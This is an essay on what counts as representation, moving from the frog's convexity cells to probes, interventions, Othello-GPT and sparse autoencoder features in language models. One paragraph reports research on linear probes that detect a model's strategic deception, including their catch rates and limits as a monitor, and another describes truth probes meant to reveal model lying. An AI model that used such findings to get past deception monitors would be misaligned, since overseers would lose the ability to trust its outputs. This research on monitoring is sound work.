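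Aizawa (1994), in *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*, replies with a counterexample that uses a row of dominoes. The first domino knocks over two others, and a fourth falls only if both of them hit it. The fourth knocks over the rest of the row, and the last one starts a motor that moves the whole box. The arrangement has several channels from one source and an effect on behaviour, as Lloyd requires, but the falling dominoes don't represent anything. Aizawa also notes that a single better sensor could make Squint just as reliable, and that people who are deaf in one ear still represent what they hear. Having several channels can therefore improve a receptor, but it doesn't seem to be what turns a receptor into a representation.

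Tyler Burge requires the inputs to produce a *perceptual constancy*, such as the stable perceived size that Schulte also appealed to. The frog's convexity cell, on its own, has no size constancy. A fly half a centimetre long at a distance of 10 centimetres takes up about 2.9 degrees of the visual field. So does an object 5 centimetres long at a distance of a metre, and the cell cannot distinguish the two by size.

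Suppose that an animal also has a receptor for distance, and that a later stage multiplies the two signals. For small angles measured in radians,

size ≈ angle × distance.

The fly gives 0.05 × 10 cm = 0.5 cm, and the larger object gives 0.05 × 100 cm = 5 cm. When the fly's distance halves to 5 cm, its angle doubles to 0.1, so the result is still 0.5 cm. The later stage therefore tracks the object's size, which the angle alone did not.

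Burge takes constancies to be roughly the lower limit of representation. As Ward explains, Burge thinks that states below this limit only register how the sense organs are being stimulated, whereas perception concerns a world independent of them. If Burge is right and the two receptors evolved first, the historical and constructive claims hold for this animal but the constitutive claim does not, because its perception of size consists of two receptors and a multiplication, and neither receptor represents anything.

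A liberal will ask why the first receptor doesn't represent an angle and the second a distance. Burge can't answer just by pointing to the constancy, because he defines a constancy as a capacity to *represent* something as the same despite large changes in how it stimulates the senses. He admits that it therefore can't serve as an independent test for representation. The multiplication shows that the later state follows something new, but Burge needs a further argument to show that representation begins there.

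### Freeing a state from one response

Other proposals concern what a state does rather than what causes it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe observed that the same list of groceries can be a shopping list or an inventory. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag when it is a shopping list, but in the list when it is an inventory. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that the simplest representations both describe how things are and direct action. When a hen calls her chicks to food, the call means both "here's food now" and "come here now and eat". It leads the chicks straight to wherever she has found food, without their first forming a belief about the food, consulting a desire to eat and then deciding to go.

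If the frog's cell represents anything, it would fit this description well, since its firing could mean both that there is food at a certain place and that the frog should strike there. Millikan insists that such a state is more primitive than either a description or a command, rather than a combination of the two. Separate descriptions and commands are useful only to an animal that can combine descriptions with goals and commands with facts, which requires a further mechanism, a capacity for practical inference.

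Spurrett's *The Natural History of Desire* summarises Kim Sterelny's account of how this separation might have come about. The account starts with detection systems that connect one cue directly to one response. An animal can improve on this by using several cues (*robust tracking*) and by being able to respond in a wider range of ways (*response breadth*). Simple detection works well where the things that matter to the animal have obvious signs. Where they don't, selection can favour *decoupled* representations, which track something in the world but don't have the function of controlling any particular behaviour. An animal that registers a leopard in this way could hide, climb, warn others or avoid the area the next day.

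Sterelny regards decoupled representations as similar to beliefs. Christensen (2009), in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, objects that Sterelny's definition, properly applied, covers representations in nearly all multicellular animals and doesn't capture what is special about belief. If Christensen is right, decoupling is only an early step towards human thought.

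Ward applies a similar idea to *directive* states, which shape what a system does rather than carrying information about the world. The directive counterpart of a receptor is a *trigger*, a state that reliably produces one behaviour. For example, when a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, it makes a muscle contract, but Ward denies that it represents the command "contract". On Ward's account, a directive state is a representation only if it meets two conditions:

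1. It makes a *specific* contribution to some outcome, so that small changes in the state produce small changes in the outcome.
2. It is *decouplable* from any particular behaviour, so that it could bring about the outcome by different behaviours in different conditions.

A state in a monkey's premotor cortex can meet both conditions. It leads the monkey to grasp an object, but the movements depend on where the hand starts, how slippery the object is and whether a finger is injured. The state would qualify even if the monkey had always grasped things in the same way, as long as the monkey would have adjusted its movements if necessary. The first condition excludes states that contribute to many different actions. Parts of the cerebellum help a person keep their balance while throwing a ball, but they don't represent "throw the ball", because they also help with balance during many other actions.

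Carolyn Price suggested that what matters is whether a movement serves different functions on different occasions. Ward objects that the flagellum of even an internally simple bacterium may carry it towards food on one occasion and away from danger on another. Ward's own condition concerns the state that causes the movement. Ward accepts the implication that neuroscientists should attribute directive content much more sparingly.

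The view seems to conflict with work on signalling games, where several authors treat a signal as more of a command the more closely it is tied to one act. Ward replies that these authors assume the signal is a representation and ask only what kind it is. By Ward's standard, the signals in the urn game would be mere triggers of the receiver's acts if each could produce its result in only one way. The same is true of the simplified frog's cell as a cause of the strike. Ward takes no position on whether receptors represent the conditions that set them off.

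### When the thing is absent

A further step is to use internal states offline, without the input that normally triggers them. For example, place cells may let a rat compare routes before it sets off. Squint's sensors can also fire when there is no light, but this doesn't help Squint.

Godfrey-Smith suggests how signalling might be extended to offline use, by treating memory as a message that an animal sends to its future self. The sender is the animal when it sees where food is, the receiver is the same animal later, when it is hungry, and the signal is whatever change lasts in its brain in the meantime. He thinks the analogy may be weak for some kinds of memory but close for memory that the brain can write to and later read. Once again, the richer capacity needs a new mechanism, this time for storing the signal.

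### A gradient or a boundary?

The best argument for a gradient is that each of these improvements comes in degrees. The signal in the urn game went from 0 to 1 bit in small steps, and an animal can gain one more input, or one more response, at a time. A boundary would also depend on how finely we distinguish stimulations and behaviours. An object that moves a millimetre further away stimulates the eye slightly differently. If that counts as a different stimulation, then, as Ward acknowledges, even early sensory states show some constancy. If beating 80 and 90 times a minute are different behaviours, a heart has more than one way to circulate the blood.

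Ward considers two ways to stop this. We could let the purpose of an explanation settle which differences matter, but then a state might be a representation for one purpose and not for another. Or we could count two behaviours as different only if the system that uses the state treats them as different, but this may be circular. If neither works, any sharp line looks arbitrary, and it is natural to conclude that receptors have some content, though much less than perceptions and beliefs.

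The case for a boundary starts from Aizawa's observation that reliability comes in degrees but representation typically does not. A state can be right more or less often, but it either has a condition for being right or it doesn't. A gradual process can also produce something new. Masons build an arch stone by stone, for example, but it can't stand without support until the last stone is in place. Burge grants that some cases are borderline, and that anatomy shows a continuum from an amoeba's sensitivity to light to human vision, but thinks that explaining vision in mammals requires a distinctive kind of psychological state. Ward gives a similar reason for a boundary in action. We can explain what a state does by describing causes if it always produces the same movement, but if it produces whatever movement will achieve a grasp, we also need to mention the grasp.

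The argument for a gradient shows that the boundary is vague, but a vague boundary can still separate different kinds of thing. The more serious difficulty is that the proposed boundaries fall in different places. For example, Squint combines two inputs but has only one response, and a circadian clock can run for days without light but has no perceptual constancy. Burge's limit is suited to explaining perception and Ward's to explaining action, and neither limit follows from the other.

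The frog that philosophers discuss doesn't help us choose between these requirements for representation, because its cell meets none of them. The cell has one response and no constancy, and the frog never uses it to deal with an absent fly. If the cell still represents something, that must be because of its function, as teleosemanticists hold. Richer states may have developed from cells like it, but that isn't evidence for or against the cell representing anything.

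## What probes and interventions show about content in a network

Arguments about the frog rely on a simplified animal whose evolutionary history is mostly guesswork. For a neural network, researchers can have the training data, the weights and every activation, so they can turn some of the philosophers' requirements into experiments. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input, such as whether a noun is plural:

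1. *Information.* The activations carry information about the property.
2. *Use.* The network uses that information to perform its task.
3. *Misrepresentation.* An activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

If representing something is just carrying information about it, Harding's information criterion is enough. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that, on this view, a successful probe is direct evidence of representation, and nothing special prevents a language model from representing the world. Harding's other two criteria are for those who think representation requires more than carrying information.

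### From criteria to experiments

Harding tests for information with a probe. Let Z be the property and h the activation. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is our uncertainty about the property, in bits, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activation. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(Z | h). If singular and plural nouns are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits. A bad probe shows very little, because somebody may find a better one.

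The test for whether a network uses information about a property is to erase that information and see whether the output gets worse. But nobody knows in advance how the later layers read out the property, or whether they do. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the later layers. An intervention counts as erasing the property only if it lowers the confidence of every successful probe of a plausible kind for that property and barely changes the outputs of probes for other properties.

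The condition about other properties guards against false positives. Given "The man with the children ___ at us", the language model BERT correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". Suppose we erase the information about which nouns are singular, and BERT then gives both verbs about the same probability. This would suggest that BERT was using that information, unless the intervention also scrambled the information about which words depend on which, because that loss could explain the result just as well.

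In one popular method of erasure, researchers train a linear probe to detect a property, delete the part of the activation that the probe reads, and repeat until linear probes can no longer detect the property. Harding notes that a nonlinear probe may still detect it. The method can also delete information about other properties if their directions overlap with the deleted ones.

To test for misrepresentation, Harding corrects the activation instead of erasing it. Suppose BERT treats "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and we suspect that an activation encodes "waltzes" as a verb. We change the activation so that the probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the activation had misrepresented the word. We can't copy in an activation from a similar sentence, because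 that would assume BERT had encoded the other sentence correctly.

Experiments can only approximate these conditions, because no one can train every probe or check every other property. Harding accepts that representation in networks is therefore a matter of degree. If two properties are so closely correlated that no intervention changes one without the other, there may be no fact about which the activation represents, as Bergman says about the frog's cell.

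Some philosophers would drop the misrepresentation criterion. Yetman argues in *Representation in large language models* (2025) that representing and misrepresenting do not explain anything on their own, so a test for representation need not mention error. For example, a network might encode a noun correctly but still produce the wrong verb because of a later step. Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), call the criterion redundant for their purposes because their account of belief already includes a standard of accuracy. These arguments bear on whether researchers need a separate test for error, but they do not show that a state could represent something without being able to misrepresent it.

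### A singular subject and a plural verb

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, apply Harding's approach to the hypothesis that a language model represents whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural and uses this to select the verb form. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the noun nearest the verb, "cabinet", is singular, so a model that only matched the verb to the nearest noun would produce "is".

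A researcher first trains a probe to read the subject's grammatical number, then erases the information about number and checks whether verbs stop agreeing with their subjects. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri et al., 2022) reports an experiment of this kind. It distinguishes *spurious* encodings, which a probe can read but the network may not use, from *functional* encodings, which the network relies on. Erasing the information about number made the network worse at agreement.

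The AlterRep method rewrites a grammatical property instead of erasing it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports that BERT's choice of verb depends on how it encodes the boundaries of relative clauses, in a way consistent with the rules of English. The paper treats such experiments as preliminary evidence that language models represent syntax.

For the analysis of errors, Millière and Buckner imagine that a model predicts a plural verb after a singular subject, as in "The key to the cabinets are". The researcher checks what the probe reads. If it reads "singular", this activation was right and the mistake arose elsewhere. If it reads "plural", the researcher corrects the activation. Suppose that the probe is linear and reads "plural" whenever w · h + b is positive. One way to reverse the reading is to replace h with

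h′ = h − 2(w · h + b)w / (w · w).

Then w · h′ + b = −(w · h + b), so a reading of 1.5 becomes −1.5, and nothing changes in the directions perpendicular to w. If the model now predicts "is", we have evidence that the wrong number caused the wrong verb.

Millière and Buckner propose this as a test and say the evidence it would give is defeasible. For example, a direction that only made plural verbs more probable, whatever the subject, would also pass. To rule this out, we could let the text continue and check whether the correction also changes a later pronoun from "they" to "it".

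### What makes the plural reading wrong?

Researchers must decide which reading of an activation is correct before they can correct it. Suppose a state responds to plural subjects and occasionally to singular subjects with a plural noun nearby. The disjunction problem then returns, since the state could mean "plural subject, or singular subject near a plural noun" and never be wrong. Erasing the state can't settle which meaning it has, because the effects would be the same on either reading. Millière and Buckner therefore say that the tests for information and use can't distinguish a representation from a mere causal link, and that a theory of content has to supply the standard, usually by appealing to function.

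*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue between an AI researcher and a philosopher, presents misrepresentation as a challenge for people who interpret networks. We say that an image classifier mistook a raccoon for a cat because we have our own standard for what it should classify as a cat. Philosophers wanted to explain how a state can be wrong "by its own lights", without relying on an interpreter's standard. A language model may write that the earth is flat when that is the likely continuation. The philosopher suggests that the model is then predicting the text well by its own lights, and so isn't misrepresenting anything.

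This argument is more convincing about a model's finished sentences than about its internal states. If the next word in a text is "is", and the network gave most of the probability to "are" because an internal state marked the subject as plural, then the network predicted badly and we can say which state was responsible. But judging states by how well they help predict text may support a slightly different content. Suppose writers mistakenly put a plural verb after "The key to the cabinets" one time in ten. The best prediction then gives plural verbs a probability of 0.1, and the most useful state for making it may track how likely a plural verb is, rather than whether the subject is plural. The two nearly always go together, so most experiments on agreement won't distinguish them.

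The dialogue's answer is to look at training. If training optimised a state to be active when horses are present, the state represents horses, even if a cow at night sometimes activates it. This is teleosemantics applied to networks, and it means we can't determine content by studying only the finished network. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why a sceptic might demand something like this. Any network that predicts text efficiently will contain internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the text, so finding such a correlation doesn't show that the variable is about anything. They also mention philosophers who think it is enough that other people can assess the system's uses of a concept as correct or incorrect. Language models plausibly meet that condition, but this view gives up the idea that a system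 can be wrong by its own standards.

A commenter on the dialogue prefers a test that doesn't depend on history. Activating "horse" in response to a cow at night is a mistake if it leads to bad predictions, such as confidently expecting to see a horse when someone switches on a torch. If the state made a horse's coat and a cow's seem equally likely, it might mean "horse or cow at night". The proposal suits language models, because we can compare their predictions with the actual next word. But it explains errors in internal states by errors in predictions, so it needs a separate account of what makes a prediction wrong. It also doesn't help with the philosophers' frog, which strikes without predicting anything.

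### A network trained on Othello

In the classic experiment on a network's model of its surroundings, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022, *Emergent World Representations*) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The network received only lists of moves, such as C5 or D6, with no information about the rules or the board, and learned to predict legal next moves.

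After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained it on data without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. The error rate rose only to 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20 per cent, but nonlinear probes got as low as 1.7 per cent, which suggested that the network encoded the board in a complicated way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network instead encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Linear probes for "mine", "yours"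 and "empty" were up to 99.6 per cent accurate. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, and no weighted sum can compute that combination. The earlier researchers had been right to look for the state of the board, but their linear probes failed because they were trained to read each disc's colour rather than whose it was.

Li and colleagues also changed the activations until the probe's output indicated a different colour for one disc, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Changing the activations reduced the average number of wrong predictions per position from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 for boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda and colleagues did about as well by simply adding a direction to the activations. So the network uses the information about the board to predict moves.

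To get these results, Li and colleagues had to repeat the change at several layers. In one example, they changed a disc's colour at a single layer and the next layer restored the true colour. This looks like the ability to detect errors that Gładziejewski requires of an internal map, although the network may just have recomputed the disc's colour from the list of moves.

Nanda and colleagues later found that from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. This complicates the view that it first computes the board and then uses it to find moves. Changing the network's internal board still changed its predictions late in the game, so they suggest that it has more than one way of finding legal moves.

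In 2024, other researchers found evidence that the network works out the board using many local rules. According to one rule, if someone has played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule misfires when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers correct the result. Their best guess was that the network has a large collection of such rules rather than one general procedure, though they couldn't rule out that it has both. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees to search for neurons that follow rules, and still describes the network as updating a model of the board and using it to predict moves. The local rules therefore explain how the network computes its model of the board, and do not show that it lacks one.

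Rules that apply to particular squares matter to a structuralist, who holds that an internal model must work through relations between its parts. If the network uses such rules, the fact that B4 is next to C4 may be only tacit in the weights. The 64 squares could then be 64 separate vehicles, each matched to its own condition. Li and colleagues found signs that the probes' directions for neighbouring squares form a rough grid, but this doesn't show that the network uses the grid.

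The basic result extends beyond one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board, and that the learned features were very similar across models.

### Probes for truth

A probe that could detect whether a language model takes a statement to be true might reveal when the model is lying. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell, and separately Burns and colleagues, reported that they could decode from a model's activations whether a statement was true. Azaria and Mitchell described this as extracting the model's "internal belief".

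Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes of both kinds and found that they failed on negated sentences. A probe trained on sentences like "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" could fail this way because the true sentences are also the ones whose words usually go together. The probe could reach perfect accuracy by detecting only that pattern, and would then classify "Paris is not in France" as true and "Paris is not in Japan" as false. Testing it on more sentences without "not" would not expose the problem, just as more photographs of dogs can't show whether a unit responds to dogs or to fluffy things.

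Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that information about truth is not a belief unless the system uses it appropriately. Williams and colleagues describe how this criticism influenced later experiments. Marks and Tegmark (2024) built new datasets to address the failures to generalise, and intervened on the activations to check that the directions they found affected the model's output. Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed that a belief-like state should be accurate, coherent (for instance, it shouldn't represent both a sentence and its negation as true), uniform across subjects, and used by the system. They think a state can meet these four standards to a greater or lesser degree.

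More recent probes have done better at a narrower task. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to distinguish a model's honest responses from its deceptive ones. At a threshold where the probe wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, it caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses in their tests. They still considered this insufficient as a robust defence. The ordinary conversations had nothing to do with deception, so the 1 per cent figure doesn't measure how often the probe would flag an honest discussion of deception. Some errors of that kind would be acceptable in a monitoring tool, but they would undermine the claim that the direction represents "I am deceiving".

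### A familiar name

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced some false answers by Claude 3.5 Haiku to features that respond to well-known people and things. When someone asks the model a question, features that lead it to say it doesn't know are active by default, and the features for well-known people and things suppress them. The model therefore answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan and declines one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. When the researchers artificially activated the suppressing features, the model made up a sport for Batkin.

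The same mechanism can fail without any interference. The model recognised the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and when asked to name one of his papers, it gave the title of a well-known paper that he didn't write. The familiar name probably suppressed the default, although the model had no correct title to offer.

Whether this was misrepresentation depends on what the signal means. If it means "this name is familiar", it was true, and the error was in how the rest of the network used it. If it means "the answer is available", it was false. The choice resembles the one between Neander and Millikan. The mechanism that produces the signal responds to names, which favours the first reading. The part of the network that uses the signal stops the model from declining to answer, which helps only if the model can answer. This favours the second reading.

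Harding's test for misrepresentation checks whether an error in a given content caused a bad output. We have to choose the content before we can run the test, so it can't determine which content the signal has. If the signal means "the answer is available", its correct value is "no". We could weaken the signal, and if the model then declined to answer, we would conclude that the signal had misrepresented whether the answer was available. If the signal means "this name is familiar", it already has its correct value, so there is nothing to correct.

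Facts about training could help us choose between the readings. If training strengthened the signal because it helped the model answer when it could and decline when it couldn't, we would have some reason to prefer the reading about answers. But the signal would have done this by tracking familiarity, much as frogs get food by detecting small dark moving things.

### How strong a claim?

Researchers often rely on very different kinds of evidence when they say that a network "represents" something. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six levels of claim about a feature. The table lists these levels and adds where the results above would fall.

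| Level | What the claim says | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | some decoder predicts the feature better than a guess made without the activations | linear probes for black and white discs |
| 2. Accessibility | a decoder of a stated kind recovers the feature to a stated accuracy | probes for grammatical number; linear probes for "mine" and "yours"; truth probes on sentences like those in their training |
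| 3. Identification | a method recovers the feature's direction itself, apart from order, sign and scale | none of these probes alone |
| 4. Functional substitution | replacing the activations with a reconstruction preserves the network's behaviour | none of these experiments |
| 5. Causal deployment | intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | erasing number; changing discs; activating the signal for a known answer |
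| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | the account predicts internal and behavioural results that nobody used in constructing it | Othello-GPT, in part |

Shi and colleagues use "representation" for the weakest claim on their scale, which roughly corresponds to Harding's information criterion. Higher levels don't always include the lower ones. A decoder can recover a feature's values without revealing the direction the network itself uses for it, and a reconstruction can preserve behaviour without working the same way as the original.

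Othello-GPT comes closest to the sixth level. The hypothesis that it uses a model of the board correctly predicted what would happen on boards that no legal game could produce. But if the network always computed the board before the moves, the board should appear in an earlier layer than the moves, and late in the game it often doesn't. The hypothesis therefore has to include the additional pathways that Nanda and colleagues suggest.

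None of the six levels requires that a feature be able to be wrong. A faithful account of a thermostat would predict every movement of its metal strip, but Ramsey would still say that the strip only passes on a cause. The evidence about the familiar name likewise reaches the fifth level on either reading of the signal, although the model's internal state was true on one reading and false on the other.

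## What a sparse autoencoder feature can be said to represent

A probe can find only a property that a researcher has already thought of and labelled. The researchers who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's false answers did not have to guess in advance that the model had a signal for familiar names, because their method breaks activations into many small parts before anyone names them. The best-known method of this kind, the sparse autoencoder, yields thousands of candidate vehicles, and researchers then have to work out what content, if any, each one has.

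### How the autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector h from one layer of a network, passes it through a middle layer of m units, and tries to reproduce h at the other end. The *encoder* computes how active each unit is:

zᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + bᵢ),

where eᵢ is a row of weights and bᵢ is a constant. For any one input, most of the units should be at zero. The *decoder* gives each unit a direction dᵢ of length one and adds up the directions in proportion to the units' activity:

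ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c.

Training adjusts all these weights and constants to reduce the average loss over a very large number of activations:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ).

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalises activity, which favours reconstructions that use few units, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k most active units.

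Suppose h = (1.2, 1.6) and the decoder has the directions (1, 0) for "red", (0, 1) for "square" and (0.6, 0.8) for "red square". The autoencoder can reproduce h exactly with 1.2 of "red" and 1.6 of "square", or with 2 of "red square". If λ is 0.1, the sparsity penalty is 0.28 for the first solution and 0.20 for the second. The loss is therefore lower when the autoencoder uses the unit for the combination, whether or not the larger network treats red squares as a separate category. This is one way a method could report the coloured shapes that Smith worried about.

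Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain that few units should be active at a time because a single sentence involves only a few of the huge number of concepts in all the text on the internet. To cover so many concepts, the autoencoders have many more units than the activations have numbers. For the language model Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 units to describe activations of 2,304 numbers, with between 80 and 320 units active at a time.

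Researchers also call such a unit a feature, but "unit" is a clearer name for the part of the autoencoder, because that part may not match anything in the larger network.

### Labels from causes

To label a unit, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most and have a language model describe what they have in common. In the version Korznikov and colleagues used, a model reads up to 15 such passages and writes a short description, such as "math expressions". Another copy of the model then uses the description to predict which of 100 passages activate the unit. Half of them do, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

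This procedure treats the unit as a receptor and names it after what activates it, as Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to do when they considered calling the frog's cells "bug perceivers". It also has the same problems. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 study of BERT in which people looked for patterns in the sentences that most activated a single coordinate. They found a pattern in 80 per cent of these sets, compared with 82 per cent of the sets for random directions and only 14 per cent of random collections of sentences. One coordinate received three confident but incompatible descriptions, depending on which body of text the sentences came from. A description can therefore be true of the examples but give little information about the network.

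### Labels from effects

We could instead label a unit by what the network does when someone amplifies or removes it. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes the encoder as reading from the network's activations and the decoder as writing into them. The encoder weights eᵢ determine what turns the unit on, and the decoder direction dᵢ determines what the unit adds. The loss doesn't require eᵢ and dᵢ to match, so the two labels can differ.

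Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, illustrate this with an imagined unit that is active for words like "cat" and "kitten". Amplifying it makes the network more likely to produce "cute" and "lovely". The unit's causes and effects therefore suggest different labels, cats and affection. They propose describing the whole mapping, from mentions of cats to affectionate language.

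They also looked for real cases in Gemma-2-2B, using an AI agent to test descriptions of each unit's causes and effects. To test the causes, the agent writes prompts that should activate the unit and similar prompts that shouldn't. To test the effects, it amplifies the unit and checks which words become more or less probable. Both descriptions passed for 215 of 250 units. In 29.3 per cent of these, the two descriptions expressed the same concept. For example, one unit responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone". In 63.7 per cent, the concepts were different but related. One such unit responds to tourism and promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia". The remaining 7 per cent had no clear connection, such as a unit that responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". A language model sorted the units into these groups and the researchers reviewed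 its judgements, so the exact shares depend on how broadly one defines a concept.

A difference between the two labels does not by itself show that something is wrong. The belief that it is raining makes people take umbrellas, but it is a belief about rain. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives a similar example. One unit in Gemma-2 is active on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no clear effect, but amplifying it strongly made the network repeat "school", as we would expect if the unit indicated that the previous word was "primary". The unit for "progress" is harder to explain this way, because thinking about progress is not a reason to write "whilst".

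### What would the cat unit represent?

If a state represents whatever reliably causes it, the imagined unit represents mentions of cats, regardless of its effects. Neander would probably agree that it represents mentions of cats, but for a different reason. If training shaped the earlier layers to respond to mentions of cats, then doing so is those layers' function.

Millikan would ask when the later layers' response was useful in training. Making "cute" more probable improved the network's predictions only when such a word came next. The activation would therefore mean that affectionate language is coming, and cats would only be evidence of it. Shea's theory supports the same reading, because the link with cats helps prediction only through the further link with affectionate words.

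These readings conflict on particular texts. Suppose the network is processing a veterinary report about a cat's kidneys. The unit is active and "cute" becomes slightly more probable, but the next word is "function". The activation was true if it meant that the text mentions a cat, and false if it meant that an affectionate word was next. Millikan's idea that simple representations both describe and direct would allow us to keep both labels. Like a hen's food call, the activation could mean "there's a cat here" and "use affectionate words" at once.

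Ramsey could accept every measurement and still deny that the unit represents anything, because it seems only to make affectionate words more probable when cats are mentioned. A structuralist would ask whether the network uses relations between this unit and others. Someone who requires explicit content would ask whether later layers combine the unit's signal with other information, for instance to stop it from promoting "cute" in a veterinary report. If they do, the unit is less like the philosophers' frog than the pair of labels suggests.

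### Reading the weights

A unit's effects may not concern particular words. Liu and Deng estimated what units do from the weights alone. They compared each encoder row with the network's input word vectors, and each decoder direction with the vectors the network uses to score possible next words. They called a unit "semantic" if it picked out a tight cluster of related words. Only about a quarter of the units in two Gemma-2 models were semantic by the decoder comparison. That figure depends on their thresholds, but the pattern across layers was stable when they varied them. In Llama-3.1-8B, semantic units in the early layers mostly detected input words, and those in the late layers mostly predicted output words.

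To test these readings, they set only one unit to zero at a time. In each layer they tested, they paired each of 100 semantic units with a non-semantic unit of similar strength that was active at the same point in the text. They then measured how much the score of the word most closely associated with the unit changed. The semantic unit had the larger effect in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs. Median changes across the tests were 0.8 to 7.1 for the semantic units and 0.02 to 0.13 for the non-semantic units.

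Other units affect which tokens the next layer's attention heads attend to. Some make the current token attend to a few particular kinds of earlier token, and others make later tokens attend to the current one. Removing a unit of the first type changed the relevant attention more than removing a comparable unit did, by a median ratio of at least 43 in every test. For the second type, the ratio was at least 9. A label such as "promotes the word *freezer*" cannot describe this kind of effect. A theory that bases content on use would have to take account of what the attention heads then do.

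### The same unit in different contexts

Effect-side labels assume that a unit has much the same effect each time. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues tested this in Gemma-2-2B with three types of autoencoder (*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, 2026). They removed the same unit in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next words changed. Each removal gives a vector of score changes, one per word. If the vectors for a unit all point the same way, the unit has a consistent effect, though its strength may vary.

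They chose one group of units for their role in facts about which country a city is in. They had enough contexts to analyse 10,632 of these units, and only 25 had a single consistent direction of effect. Roughly a fifth showed some simpler pattern, usually spread over several directions. The other group came from tasks whose answers depend on the prompt, such as finding an earlier sequence of random words and copying the word that followed it. Of 239 selections across tasks and autoencoders, only three had a consistent direction, three more had effects confined to a few dimensions, and the rest were diffuse or fitted no pattern.

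These units still affected the network's performance. In one task, the network had to find the clue words in a prompt and give the label that earlier examples attached to them. Removing nine units together reduced its accuracy from 100 per cent to 18.4 per cent, whereas removing nine comparable units left it at 93.6 per cent on average.

A state that helps the network copy a word should promote "apple" in one text and "car" in another. On Ward's account, a directive representation can bring about one outcome through different behaviours, so variable effects could count in favour of representation. But a unit's effects could also vary because they are unrelated. To rule this out, we would need to show that the effects all serve the same outcome, such as copying the right word. The results come from one layer of one fairly small model, and many units did not fit any of the patterns that the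 researchers tested for.

### Autoencoders with nearly random directions

If an autoencoder discovers the network's own features, an autoencoder that can't learn them should do much worse. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by starting the decoder's directions at random and keeping each one close to its starting direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

The restricted autoencoders scored nearly as well as the fully trained ones:

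| Measure | Nearly random directions | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the activations' variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well descriptions predict when a unit is active | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a named concept from a single unit | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

In the editing test, the researchers copied selected units' values from a text about Tokyo into one about Paris. A good edit makes the network place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. Nearly random directions did as well as trained ones, which is striking because the test intervenes on a causal role. One likely reason for the good scores in detecting concepts is that, with tens of thousands of units to choose from, some will match any given concept by chance.

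Training can still change a "nearly random" direction substantially. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can also have a cosine of 0.6 to a second direction set freely by training, whereas two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6, though both were still higher than one might expect from untrained directions.

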